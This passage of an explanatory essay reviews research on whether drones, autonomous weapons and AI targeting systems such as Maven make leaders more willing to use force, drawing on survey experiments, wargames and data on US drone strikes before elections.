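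Leaders may also hold back because they believe the public won't tolerate many deaths, whether or not that is true. In a survey quoted by History News Network, 78% of American officers, and almost as many of their civilian counterparts, agreed that the public "will rarely tolerate large numbers of U.S. casualties in military operations." Hugh Shelton, the country's top military officer in the late 1990s, proposed a "Dover Test" for any use of force, which asked whether the public was prepared to see coffins arrive at Dover, the air base that receives the dead. This is the most direct evidence that expected deaths can restrain a government, and it shows why remote weapons would appeal to leaders. But it doesn't show that the officials' fears stopped any particular war.

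If the prospect of sacrifice prevents wars, countries with a draft should start fewer of them. According to Margulies's *Drafting restraint*, there is little evidence that they do, even though a draft lowers public support for war in experiments. Margulies suspects this is partly because statistical studies have treated all drafts alike, whether or not they increase the burden of war enough to matter. The type of government may also make a difference. In the formal model in Warren's *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War*, a volunteer army leads to more wars where leaders need strong public support to start one, but a pure draft leads to more wars where weak support is enough.

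The prospect of deaths also cannot restrain a leader who expects few. If Plehve really hoped for a short, victorious war in 1904, he was presumably not worrying about tens of thousands of Russian dead. Safer weapons would not have changed such a leader's mind, because he already thought the war would be easy. They matter more for a leader who wants a war but would otherwise decide against it because he foresees heavy losses.

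## Do drones make the public readier to use force?

If people oppose wars because they fear for their own soldiers, they should be more willing to support an attack by drones. Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments, in which people are randomly assigned to groups that read different versions of the same scenario. Differences between the groups' answers should therefore come from the wording.

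### Drones compared with ground troops

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, report a series of these experiments with Americans. In one, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults imagined being the secretary of defense and chose between two proposed attacks. Each attack had six features: the weapon, the target, the aim, the chance of success, the likelihood of civilian deaths, and the support or opposition of an international body. A computer set each feature at random, and each person made five choices. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people chose an attack, averaged over the others.

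| Change to the proposed attack | Effect on the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ground troops instead of drones | −7.3 |
| Crewed aircraft instead of drones | −1.4 (could be chance) |
| High instead of low chance of success | +18.3 |
| High instead of low likelihood of civilian deaths | −15.9 |
| Protecting oil shipments from a foreign state instead of denying al-Qaeda a base | −10.9 |
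| Stopping genocide instead of denying al-Qaeda a base | +3.2 (could be chance) |
| Attacking a commander instead of low-level fighters | +7.8 |
| Opposition instead of support from NATO allies | −8.2 |

People picked one attack from each pair, so the average attack had a 50% chance of being chosen. The effects of the weapons imply a chance of about 53% for drone attacks and 46% for attacks by ground troops. Drones made an attack more attractive, but a high chance of success mattered more than twice as much. If the effects simply add up, people would also prefer a ground attack unlikely to kill civilians to a drone strike likely to kill them.

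People mainly preferred to keep troops off the ground, and crewed aircraft were almost as popular as drones. Walsh and Schulzke think crewed aircraft did so well because American pilots have faced little danger for decades, at least from enemies without good air defences. If so, a country that already controls the skies gains little public support by switching from crewed aircraft to drones. The United States could fight popular, low-casualty air campaigns before it had armed drones.

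Republicans and Democrats preferred drones to ground troops by similar margins, 10 and 9 points. But Republicans were more supportive of attacks in general, rating the average plan 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.9 among Democrats.

People asked to choose between two attacks have to pick one even if they dislike both, so their choice doesn't show whether they would support attacking at all. In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke therefore described a single plan. Respondents read a news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen, from which terrorists had tried to bomb an American airliner. Depending on the version, the United States was going to attack the bases with drones, bombs from crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The researchers gave the story to a representative sample of 1,000 adults and to 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

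Support was high whichever weapon people read about. In the representative group, people who read about paratroopers had 28% lower odds of giving the plan their strongest support than people who read about drones. If 40 out of 100 people would give a drone strike their strongest support, about 32 would do so for paratroopers. This estimate adjusts for age, party and similar characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference was smaller and only weakly significant. In the online group, the odds were 35 to 37% lower for paratroopers than for drones. Again, neither group clearly distinguished between drones and crewed aircraft.

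Respondents who read about an attack by paratroopers expected more American deaths, but expectations of success and of civilian deaths hardly depended on the weapon. This suggests that people preferred drones because they kept Americans safe, not because they seemed more effective. The drone story stated that no American would be at risk, which weakens this evidence. However, respondents in the first experiment also thought drones were the safest option, without being told so.

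### Which missions gain the most

Drones had a larger advantage when the country seemed to have less at stake. Walsh and Schulzke wrote twelve more news stories about Yemen, combining the three weapons with four aims, and about 300 people read each one. The United States was going to:

- kill al-Qaeda leaders planning attacks on Americans;
- destroy missiles that Yemen was threatening to fire at oil tankers;
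- help a friendly government that was losing to rebels; or
- stop Yemen's army from committing atrocities against ethnic minorities.

For the last three aims, support was 15 to 20 points lower for an attack by ground troops than for one by drones. For the attack on al-Qaeda, the difference was about half as large. Support for sending troops against al-Qaeda was higher than support for using drones for any other purpose. People seem to accept risks to soldiers when they think the danger to their own country is serious.

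For those who fear diversionary wars, this result should be more worrying than the averages. A leader who wants a distraction may not have an enemy as alarming as al-Qaeda to attack, and drones raised support most for less urgent missions. But support for those missions was lower to begin with, and even with drones it remained below support for counterterrorism.

Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that drones could improve humanitarian intervention by reducing the risk to soldiers, which governments seldom accept to save foreigners when their own country gains nothing. But drones would offer the same advantage to a leader who described a diversionary war as a rescue.

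### When peaceful alternatives exist

Critics of drones often describe them as a moral hazard, a term from insurance for the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the losses. Sarah Kreps and John Kaag argue that drones shift the dangers of war onto foreign civilians, which may tempt Americans to support wars that are unnecessary or unlikely to succeed. If they are right, we would expect people to care less about peaceful alternatives when drones can do the fighting.

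To test this, Walsh and Schulzke told about 1,150 people recruited online that American forces might help Iraqi troops defend an important bridge from militants. Half also read that the secretary of defense considered this a difficult decision because the alternatives, such as arming the Iraqis or flying in more Iraqi troops, were likely to work. The other half read that it was an easy decision because the alternatives would probably fail.

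Support for an attack fell by 10 to 20 points when there were good alternatives, whether the United States used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. The drop was somewhat larger for ground troops than for drones, but even with safer weapons, people still cared whether there were other ways of solving the problem.

This is reassuring only if people know the alternatives exist. Aaron Hoffman and his colleagues found that when a scenario leaves out diplomatic options, people tend to assume diplomacy has already failed, and support for force is higher. A leader who wants a war for domestic reasons is unlikely to announce that a peaceful deal would work. In the bargaining model such a deal may well exist, but the public would have to learn about it from the opposition, the press or the other government.

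### Civilian deaths and outside approval

Precise weapons can raise public support for using force, but they can also lead people to expect fewer civilian deaths. Walsh (2013), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, argued that this expectation makes people less tolerant when civilians die anyway. Two experiments supported his argument.

In a related experiment in the book, some respondents read about a precise attack by drones or crewed aircraft that would probably harm few civilians. Others read about less accurate bombing and learned that civilians had made up 35% or 50% of the dead in similar attacks. Everyone then read that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

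At first, people supported the precise attacks much more than the inaccurate bombing. After they learned that civilians had died, satisfaction fell by 0.63 on a five-point scale for the drone strike and by 0.59 for the precise attack by crewed aircraft. It barely changed among those who had read about inaccurate bombing, presumably because they had expected civilians to die. A leader who promises few civilian deaths may therefore gain more support at first but lose more if civilians are killed.

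Responses to the two precise attacks differed only in how much people wanted to pay the families of dead civilians, which averaged about $30,000 after a drone strike and about $27,000 after an attack by crewed aircraft. Both groups had read either that the insurgents could not shoot down the aircraft or that there was no crew to harm. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that concern for foreign civilians declines when the country's own personnel face even a slight danger. If so, removing that danger could make enemy civilians matter more politically, and a war that was safe for soldiers might face opposition over civilian deaths.

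The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned of the opposite, saying that remote weapons dehumanise their targets and reduce them "to data points" (cited in Lushenko, 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*). Its warning and the experiment's finding could both be true, since the experiment studied people reading about civilian deaths, and many remote strikes never reach the news.

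Law and outside approval also affect support for drone strikes. In another experiment, people were less supportive when the military could not be sure that everyone it killed would be a combatant, and this affected their support more than whether the insurgents threatened the United States or only its ally. Support also fell when they read that a strike would violate international law. When they read that it might, with experts divided, support fell in only two of four comparisons. Experts often disagree about real strikes outside war zones, so legal objections probably have less influence in practice than they did when the experiment described a strike as clearly illegal.

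An attack opposed by the United Nations Security Council was 9.6 points less popular than one supported by NATO allies, a bigger difference than that between drones and ground troops. Even an attack the Security Council supported was about 5 points less popular than one NATO allies supported. Republicans in particular were wary of the Security Council even when it agreed with the United States, so foreign approval would not legitimise a war for everyone.

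### Are people imagining a different war?

People who read that the United States is sending ground troops may picture a long occupation, while those who read about drones may picture one quick strike. If so, the difference in their answers is only partly due to the weapon, because the two groups are judging different wars.

Suppose that 60% of people would support a quick strike and 40% would support a long campaign, whichever weapon the military uses. Everyone who reads about drones imagines a quick strike, so 60% of them support using force. Half of those who read about troops imagine a quick strike and half imagine a long campaign, so 50% support using force. The experiment would show drones raising support by 10 points, even though the weapon made no difference.

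McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that earlier experiments may have exaggerated the effect of drones because leaders do not choose weapons at random. Leaders may use drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so people can infer something about the conflict from the choice of weapon. The paper revises Walsh's own finding from the original experiments, which he ran with one other researcher.

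To solve this problem, respondents in three experiments were told that the United States had chosen between drones and ground troops because of the weather, a reason unrelated to the conflict. Support for the attack then did not differ between drones and ground troops.

This seriously challenges the idea that people support drone strikes mainly because their own soldiers are safe. It fits Tanisha Fazal's finding that the number of expected casualties did not affect support for a deployment to Syria. It may also explain why drones had a larger advantage in some of the Yemen stories. Sending troops to help a government against rebels suggests a long stay, whereas a raid on a terrorist camp could be over in a day.

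Polls about real wars have the same problem. Americans favoured air strikes on Iran far more than sending ground troops, but some of that gap must reflect the size and length of the war people imagined, not only concern for the soldiers.

Drones can still matter politically despite McDonald and Walsh's result. Real leaders rarely say they chose a weapon because of the weather. If drones lead people to expect a small, short operation, a leader who announces a drone campaign may gain support from that expectation. The earlier experiments could then be a fair guide to the public's reaction in the first few days, although the later ones show that safety alone does not produce that reaction.

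That kind of support is also easier to lose. If people back a drone campaign because they expect it to be short, many may change their minds when it lasts for months, even if no soldier dies. But people don't always expect a short war. Most Americans expected a long war with Iran from the start.

### Autonomous weapons

Replacing a drone's remote pilot with software makes hardly anyone safer and adds the worry that a machine will kill the wrong person. In 2018 Walsh and Schulzke predicted that autonomous weapons would be less popular than remotely piloted ones and could cancel out the advantage drones offer a leader.

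Later research suggests that the public is less firmly opposed to autonomous weapons than previously expected. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ordinary surveys often find opposition, but experiments in the United States find that support depends on the context. The paper adds that these experiments have often used terrorists as the target, which may have inflated approval. Walsh and Schulzke's results support this concern, since people were much more willing to use any kind of force when the target was al-Qaeda.

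Support for autonomous weapons also seems to follow broader political attitudes. *AI on the Battlefield?* draws on a survey of 2,500 Americans, in which support was higher among people who liked AI in general, viewed militarism and American dominance favourably, or thought other countries were competing with the United States. This could help a leader who presents a war as part of a contest with a rival power. But the survey did not find that autonomy turns opponents of a war into supporters, and people who approve of military power presumably need less persuading.

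Other people may reject certain weapons whatever the circumstances. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) describes an experiment with Americans that varied expected civilian casualties, the effectiveness of a strike and the type of weapon. The number of casualties mattered most and effectiveness also mattered, but people held strong views about types of weapon even when the other facts changed. If autonomous weapons acquire a bad enough reputation, evidence that they are accurate may not fully overcome it.

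The unease seems to be mostly about machines that kill without a human decision. AI targeting systems are less likely to provoke it because a person formally approves each target. The public may not even think about the software, and many people who judged the 2026 Iran war would not have known which targets a computer had proposed. Polls about the war asked about military action or strikes in general, so they don't measure whether AI targeting raised or lowered support.

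Few experiments have directly tested whether AI makes people readier to start a war. The RAND dissertation's survey of Russians comes close, and it found that using robots did not significantly change support for a proposed military intervention. Moral arguments had the greatest potential to change support, which suggests that a leader would win more of it by portraying the enemy as evil than by promising to send robots.

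The Russian survey covers one scenario in one country, and Russians may hesitate to answer honestly about their government's wars. A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a small effect. Even so, the survey's finding is consistent with McDonald and Walsh's result in a very different country, and neither supports the idea that removing soldiers from danger greatly increases enthusiasm for war.

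Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much of the work a machine does and measured support for using force, trust in the system and how much people blame the drone operator when a mistake kills civilians. If the public blames an operator or a computer for a mistake, the president who ordered the war may escape some of the consequences, which would make fighting with AI politically safer for reasons unrelated to soldiers' deaths. But blaming the operator less does not necessarily protect the president, because people might blame whoever decided to use the machine.

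### From a scenario to a real crisis

Survey experiments are good at isolating one cause. In real wars, governments use drones against weak enemies, keep many strikes secret and choose missions that suit the weapon, so a popular drone campaign might have been popular even without drones. Random assignment removes these differences, provided that respondents who read about drones don't imagine a different kind of war from those who don't.

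The experiments are less useful for estimating how large the effect would be in a crisis. Respondents read a short, neutral story with clear information about the weapon. In a real crisis, people would hear the president and the opposition disagree, and most would probably pay more attention to their own party. In late April 2026, Democrats and Republicans were 69 points apart on the Iran war, far more than any difference between weapons in these experiments.

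The scenarios also describe drone strikes as safer than they may be in reality. Militants in Yemen could not hit back at a drone pilot in the United States, but Iran could hit American bases across the Middle East. Even in the experiments, some participants doubted that a drone strike would cause no American casualties. Walsh and Schulzke, however, worry that Americans used to fighting insurgents will expect a war against a well-armed state to be equally safe. A leader could exploit that expectation only until the enemy retaliated.

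Experiments usually measure people's reaction on a single day, but a leader needs support to last at least until the war ends or the next election. Most people in the Yemen experiments supported the attack before it began, as most Americans at first supported the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Support for an attack is also different from support for the person who orders it, as Trump found after the killing of Iran's leaders.

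Most importantly for diversionary war, these studies have focused on the weapon, the target and the mission rather than the leader's reasons for fighting. The Yemen stories do not mention an election, a scandal or the president's popularity, so respondents had little reason to suspect a hidden motive. But Michael Colaresi argued that such suspicion is one of the things most likely to prevent a rally.

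A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe the same foreign dispute to all participants, but tell half that the president was popular and half that he faced a damaging scandal. Within each half, some would read about drones and others about ground troops, with weather given as the reason for the choice. If drones raised support for using force equally in both halves, they would help a leader in trouble as much as a popular one.

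People might look less closely at a president's motives when no soldiers are in danger, which would make drones especially useful to a leader in trouble. Or a strike with little risk to Americans might look more like a political stunt, because the president risks less by ordering it. None of the experiments described here can distinguish between these possibilities.

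## Do leaders use force more often when their own troops are safe?

Survey experiments measure opinions about hypothetical strikes, not leaders' decisions to order real ones. The United States has the longest public record of drone strikes. As the technology matured, the number of strikes rose from around 50 under George W. Bush to more than 500 under Barack Obama, according to Political Violence at Glance's *How Will Trump Wage War?*

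The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation in London, has kept a more detailed record. Alfano, Clarr and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Drones*, used it to count strikes from 2009, when Obama took office, to 2020:

| Country | Drone strikes | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 381 | 2,111–3,440 | 257–637 |
| Afghanistan | 315 | 2,411–3,176 | 52–166 |
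| Yemen | 249 | 1,033–1,487 | 102–191 |
| Somalia | 44 | 422–564 | 5–21 |
| Total | 989 | 5,977–8,667 | 416–1,015 |

The Afghan total is probably too low, because the Bureau recorded strikes there only from 2015 and often could not tell drones from other aircraft. Under Obama the United States carried out at least one drone strike in 76% of weeks, compared with 35% in Donald Trump's first term, even though Trump let the military approve many strikes without asking the White House. But American strikes in Yemen peaked at 127 in 2017, Trump's first year.

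These figures do not show that drones made presidents more willing to use force. Without drones, the United States might have done nothing in some cases, which would support the worry about low-casualty war. In others, it might have used bombing, commando raids or larger deployments instead, which could mean that drones keep wars smaller.

### More missions, less escalation

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, thinks drones push in both directions. Leaders launch more missions, but those missions are less likely to grow into larger conflicts. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, set out four mechanisms:

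- Increased initiation: leaders order missions they would not risk with people on board.
- Tailored targeting: drones gather information, so a government can choose targets more carefully and is less likely to misjudge its enemy.
- Restrained retaliation: a government that loses a drone responds less forcefully than one that loses a pilot.
- Amplified aggression: governments are readier to shoot at an intruding aircraft if nobody is in it.

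The worry about diversionary war depends on leaders initiating force more often. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of Iran, which sent several drones into Pakistani airspace in 2017, one of which Pakistani jets shot down. Iran had rarely violated Pakistan's airspace before, although it had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have done so. Drones seem to have led Iran to do something new, but it was spying on its neighbour, which is far from starting a war.

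Lin-Greenberg also surveyed military officers and the public, and both groups were more willing to launch a mission with drones than with crewed aircraft or ground troops. In a wargame, military participants decided whether to send a drone or a crewed aircraft to watch a rival's bases or make a show of force. The wargame was a weaker test of willingness to launch a mission, because participants who chose the drone might still have sent a crewed aircraft if they had no drone.

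The dissertation's historical cases are American reconnaissance during the Cold War and Israeli drone operations from the 1960s to the late 2010s. Both countries developed drones mainly to reduce the risk to their own personnel. The Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft, crewed and uncrewed, outside combat zones. The United States generally refused to acknowledge the lost drones, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals, but it usually protested when it lost a crew. After North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force.

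### What happens after a shootdown

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone near the Syrian border, and Russia denied having lost any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, and imposed sanctions on Turkey. The comparison is unusually close because both incidents involved the same two countries, but the jet was also more valuable than the drone, and Russia may have been less patient the second time.

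*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports seven wargames designed to isolate the effect of having a crew on board. The organisers assigned 28 people with military experience to teams of three to five, mostly at random. In the scenario, the United States is supporting a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Katunian forces shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls on the Katunian side. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander.

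None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and one team moved its flights further from the border. Several participants joked about the loss, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. Two wanted to hit Katunian military sites, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

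Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey experiment. The officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived and was captured or rescued. This suggests that officers see an attack on a crewed aircraft as a different kind of act, whether or not anybody dies.

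A 2016 survey experiment described in CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* covers both halves of the theory. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked 259 Americans about a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft:

| Proposed action | Approval, drones | Approval, crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50% chance of losing them | 52% | 42% |
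| Shoot down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next enemy plane, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

A separate group of 656 people, many with military service or professional experience of drones, gave similar answers. Among 263 Indians, however, the type of aircraft made no significant difference to answers to the last two questions, and they were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. CNAS suggests that people used to border clashes, such as those over Kashmir, may react differently. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found among American officers may therefore be weaker where two hostile countries fly drones against each other.

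Military planners also differ from presidents who want to improve their ratings. A leader who wanted a war could treat a lost drone as a reason to start one. Trump did not do this in 2019, when Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack, but another president might have chosen differently.

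Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) extends the argument to more recent crises. In an MIT News interview about the book, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he imagines that the American spy plane the Soviet Union shot down in 1960 had been a drone. Without the capture of the pilot, Gary Powers, both governments could have ignored the incident, and the summit it wrecked would probably have gone ahead. He also warns that leaders who see drones as less costly may get into more confrontations, and says it is unclear what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

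A leader who wants a diversion can order a small strike more safely when escalation is unlikely, because the strike is less likely to lead to a war that the leader cannot control. But an incident that both governments can ignore is also less useful as a diversion, because it is unlikely to dominate the news.

### Cautious presidents and unpopular presidents

Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, asked whether a president's attitude to risk affects the choice between drones and crewed aircraft. They studied Bush and Obama during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013 and inferred each president's attitude from the verbs in his public statements. They found that Obama was averse to risk and relied heavily on drones, while Bush accepted more risk and was more willing to send crewed aircraft.

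This comparison is limited because it covers only two presidents and drones improved greatly between their terms. Bush might have used far more drones if he had taken office in 2009. The finding is still relevant to diversionary war because the standard theories assume different attitudes to risk. A leader who gambles for resurrection accepts the risk of a big loss for a chance at a big win, and a drone strike is unlikely to produce either. Drones seem better suited to a cautious leader who wants a modest boost. Chiozza and Goemans found that insecure leaders tend to be cautious about starting crises, so drones may change the behaviour of these leaders most.

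In *Fighting in the War Room*, Chávez and Gannon (2023) looked directly at presidents in political trouble. They collected data on about 250 American military operations between 1989 and 2021 and ranked the means of force by political risk. Ground troops were the riskiest, followed by paramilitary forces, close air support, bombing, cruise missiles and finally drones. They compared each operation with the president's disapproval rating a month earlier.

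When more people disapproved of the president, the military used less risky weapons. This was true even among operations in the same campaign, so the pattern can't be fully explained by unpopular presidents fighting different wars. Chávez and Gannon give three reasons: remote weapons put fewer soldiers in danger, the president can control them more directly, and it is easier to manage what the public hears. The data exclude CIA strikes, which presidents have controlled especially closely.

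Two of their examples show the effect at different scales. In August 1998 Bill Clinton told a senior general that al-Qaeda would find commandos, "ninja guys in black suits", more frightening than cruise missiles, but he used cruise missiles. The strikes came soon after the public learned of his affair with Monica Lewinsky, and many people accused him of staging a diversion, so such suspicions predate armed drones. The second example is Obama's withdrawal from Iraq. The commander there first proposed keeping 20,000 to 24,000 troops, then cut the figure repeatedly, to 10,000 and then 8,000, as the White House rejected his plans. Obama eventually withdrew all the troops while increasing drone strikes elsewhere.

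This is good evidence for substitution within wars that had already begun. It suggests that unpopular presidents want safer ways to fight, but it doesn't show that they start more fights.

### Drone strikes before elections

Alfano and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether weapons that keep a country's own troops safe encourage diversion. They recorded whether the United States carried out a drone strike in each week from 2009 to 2020, and compared the five weeks up to and including each presidential or midterm election with all other weeks. Under Obama, the chance of a strike was about 35 percentage points higher in the weeks before an election and returned to normal afterwards.

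The simplest alternative explanation is that the military had more reason to strike in those weeks, so Alfano and colleagues used the weather to check. According to leaked military documents, analysts send a file on a target up the chain of command to the president, and after approval the military has 60 days to strike. Clouds make strikes harder. If Obama approved an unusual number of strikes in October of an election year, a cloudy October should have pushed some of them into November but not beyond the 60 days, and this is what happened. Bad weather over three of the four countries also made a strike in the fourth more likely, but only before elections.

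Other results also fit a political motive. Strikes that killed civilians did not increase before elections, and neither did strikes that American officials never confirmed, which would not have won votes. When an election was near, Obama was more likely to mention drone strikes in speeches the week after one took place.

Television coverage seems to have influenced strikes throughout Obama's presidency. Alfano and colleagues used software to measure how negatively CNN, Fox News and MSNBC talked about him. A typical increase in negativity (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise of almost 10 percentage points in the chance of a strike that week. The relationship disappeared in weeks when a natural or industrial disaster in the United States filled the news and a strike would have been a poor distraction.

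The election result rests on only four elections, or about 20 weeks, so an increase of 35 percentage points amounts to roughly seven extra weeks with a strike in eight years. Presidents might also order more strikes before an election because they fear a terrorist attack just before the vote, which is a political motive but not a diversionary one. A terrorist attack outside the four countries could both worsen the coverage and prompt a strike, and the analysis controls only for attacks within those countries.

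Alfano and colleagues found no clear election effect under Trump. They suggest that Trump had handed much of the decision to use force to the military and used Twitter instead, posting about 30% more before elections. But their estimate for Trump covers only two elections and is too imprecise to rule out a rise almost as large as Obama's.

Whether the strikes worked is less clear. Cloudy weeks, which had fewer strikes, were followed by slightly more negative coverage of the president than expected from recent trends. In a 2020 survey experiment, Americans who imagined a weak economy approved more of the president if they also read that a drone strike had killed high-profile terrorists. Reading that the president had sent 5,000 more troops to Afghanistan made almost no difference. However, the two scenarios were not equivalent, because the drone strike had already succeeded and the deployment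 had no result yet.

These studies show that drone strikes can be diversionary in the broad sense, and they are the best evidence so far that safer weapons change what leaders in trouble do. But they all cover the same country, and its targets could not strike back at it with aircraft or missiles.

### Do countries that acquire drones fight more?

By 2025 about 100 countries had military drones of some kind, so in principle researchers could compare countries before and after they acquired them. But there seems to be no convincing test of whether countries start more disputes once they have armed drones, or whether their leaders are more likely to start them when in trouble at home. A statistical comparison of small states found no direct link between owning drones and conflict, although alliances appeared to matter.

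Comparing countries that have drones with countries that don't is difficult because those with territorial disputes or terrorism are more likely to seek drones in the first place. If they then fight more, the drones may not be the cause. China's entry into the export market might offer a way round this. From about 2011, Chinese sales made it much easier for non-democracies to buy armed drones, for reasons that had little to do with any one buyer's disputes. Researchers could check whether non-democracies then started more disputes relative to democracies, which gained less from Chinese sales. The test would be imperfect because the Arab uprisings began at almost the same time and could also have affected the number of disputes.

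According to CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann and his co-authors expected drones to lower the barriers to using force mainly inside a country's own borders or where nobody contests the airspace. The American campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia fit this pattern well. If Fuhrmann and his co-authors are right, the leaders of most countries have few foreign targets for a safe diversionary strike, and may be more tempted to use drones against rebels at home.

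### New fights or safer versions of old ones?

Drones probably replace some ground operations while increasing the total number of attacks. Suppose a government without drones would send commandos on four raids a year, but with drones it carries out one raid and 20 strikes. At most three of those strikes replaced raids, so at least 17 are additional. The number of attacks rises from four to 21, while far fewer soldiers are in danger. A researcher who looked only at ground operations would conclude that the government had become more restrained.

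Without drones, the United States probably would not have used force in most of the cases where it launched drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. It is hard to believe that it would have sent troops or bombers into these countries hundreds of times. A participant in government meetings on drones, writing for CNAS (2018), recalled that drones gave policymakers options where they had previously had none, or none as simple.

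The election results also suggest that drone strikes added to the total use of force. Drone strikes did not drop after elections, so Obama does not seem to have merely brought forward strikes planned for later. If drones were replacing crewed air strikes, crewed strikes should have fallen before elections, and they did not clearly do so. This second result is weak, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a considerable fall.

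Better data could separate the two effects more clearly:

- Records of missions that advisers proposed and leaders rejected would show whether leaders began to approve the same kinds of mission once drones could do them.
- Counts of every kind of force together, including crewed aircraft, special forces and missiles, would show whether drone strikes rose as other operations fell.
- Sudden changes in where drones can fly, such as the loss of a nearby base, would show what governments do without them. If they send crewed aircraft, the drones were substitutes. If they do nothing, the drones were adding attacks.

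To test for diversion, researchers would also have to see whether the additional attacks cluster when leaders are in trouble.

AI could make targets easier to find. Under the rules in the leaked documents, if the military did not strike within 60 days, analysts had to start the case over. An AI targeting system that built cases quickly could give a president more targets to approve in any week. The shortage of targets may have limited political strikes more than the risk to soldiers did, since that risk was already close to zero.

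### When a small strike counts as a diversionary war

Some of the strikes before Obama's elections may have been diversionary, but the United States had been fighting al-Qaeda and its allies since 2001 under an authorisation from Congress. Obama was mostly choosing when to strike within that campaign, which is different from starting a war that would otherwise not have happened.

A continuing campaign does make diversion easier in one respect, because the president can strike a militant group already on a target list without waiting for a dispute. Other governments can avoid provoking a leader who needs a conflict, as Smith's theory of strategic avoidance predicts, but a group already on the list cannot protect itself this way.

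Many of the usual statistics would also miss these strikes. Lists of militarised disputes cover only disputes between states, but the United States was attacking armed groups, often with the local government's permission. These lists would also leave out most strikes on boats carrying alleged drug smugglers. Drones could therefore make political violence abroad more common without increasing the number of recorded disputes or wars. But counting each of the 989 strikes in four countries as a war would overstate how often leaders decided to go to war.

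## Would an AI-fought war be cheap for the leader who starts it?

American drone campaigns against militants did presidents little political harm, partly because the militants could not hit back at the United States. AI could let governments attack stronger countries, and on a much larger scale, without putting many more of their own soldiers in danger. Even if such a war killed few of the attacker's soldiers, it might badly hurt its leader politically through higher prices, military spending, retaliation or failure.

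### What AI adds to drones

A remotely piloted drone needs a trained operator and a radio link. The defence analyst Arquilla writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that Ukraine deploys thousands more drones than it has trained operators. Russia also jams the links, so Ukraine has had good reason to automate. One person now often guides several drones to the battle area and identifies targets. Software then takes over for the final attack, which it can finish even if jamming cuts the link. Arquilla expects that drones that need no link will eventually attack in coordinated swarms from every direction.

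Automation mainly lets the same number of people launch more weapons. That could matter a lot to a leader who wants a diversion, because the public is unlikely to overlook a campaign against thousands of targets.

One Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy uses camouflage.

### Maven and the speed of targeting

AI also speeds up the work that comes before a strike. The main American system for this is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, a strike can go roughly like this:

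1. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map.
2. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box, and people check the labels.
3. A user selects a target, and the system compares the available weapons by distance, time to strike and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Staff can also question the system in ordinary language through a large language model, a role that Anthropic's Claude has filled.

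The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran. CSIS describes this as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but experts cited by RTÉ say it was only about twice the scale of the 2003 "Shock and Awe" assault on Iraq. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

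AI appears to reduce targeting staff by more than it increases bombing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an exercise is easier than a war, and the count of 20 excludes the people who had gathered the intelligence beforehand.

Much of that intelligence was old. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military picks fixed sites such as bases from lists it has compiled over decades, and uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. A leader who attacks an established rival, as diversionary leaders seem most likely to do, would probably already have such a list. AI should save more time against an unfamiliar enemy, or once the military has hit everything on the list.

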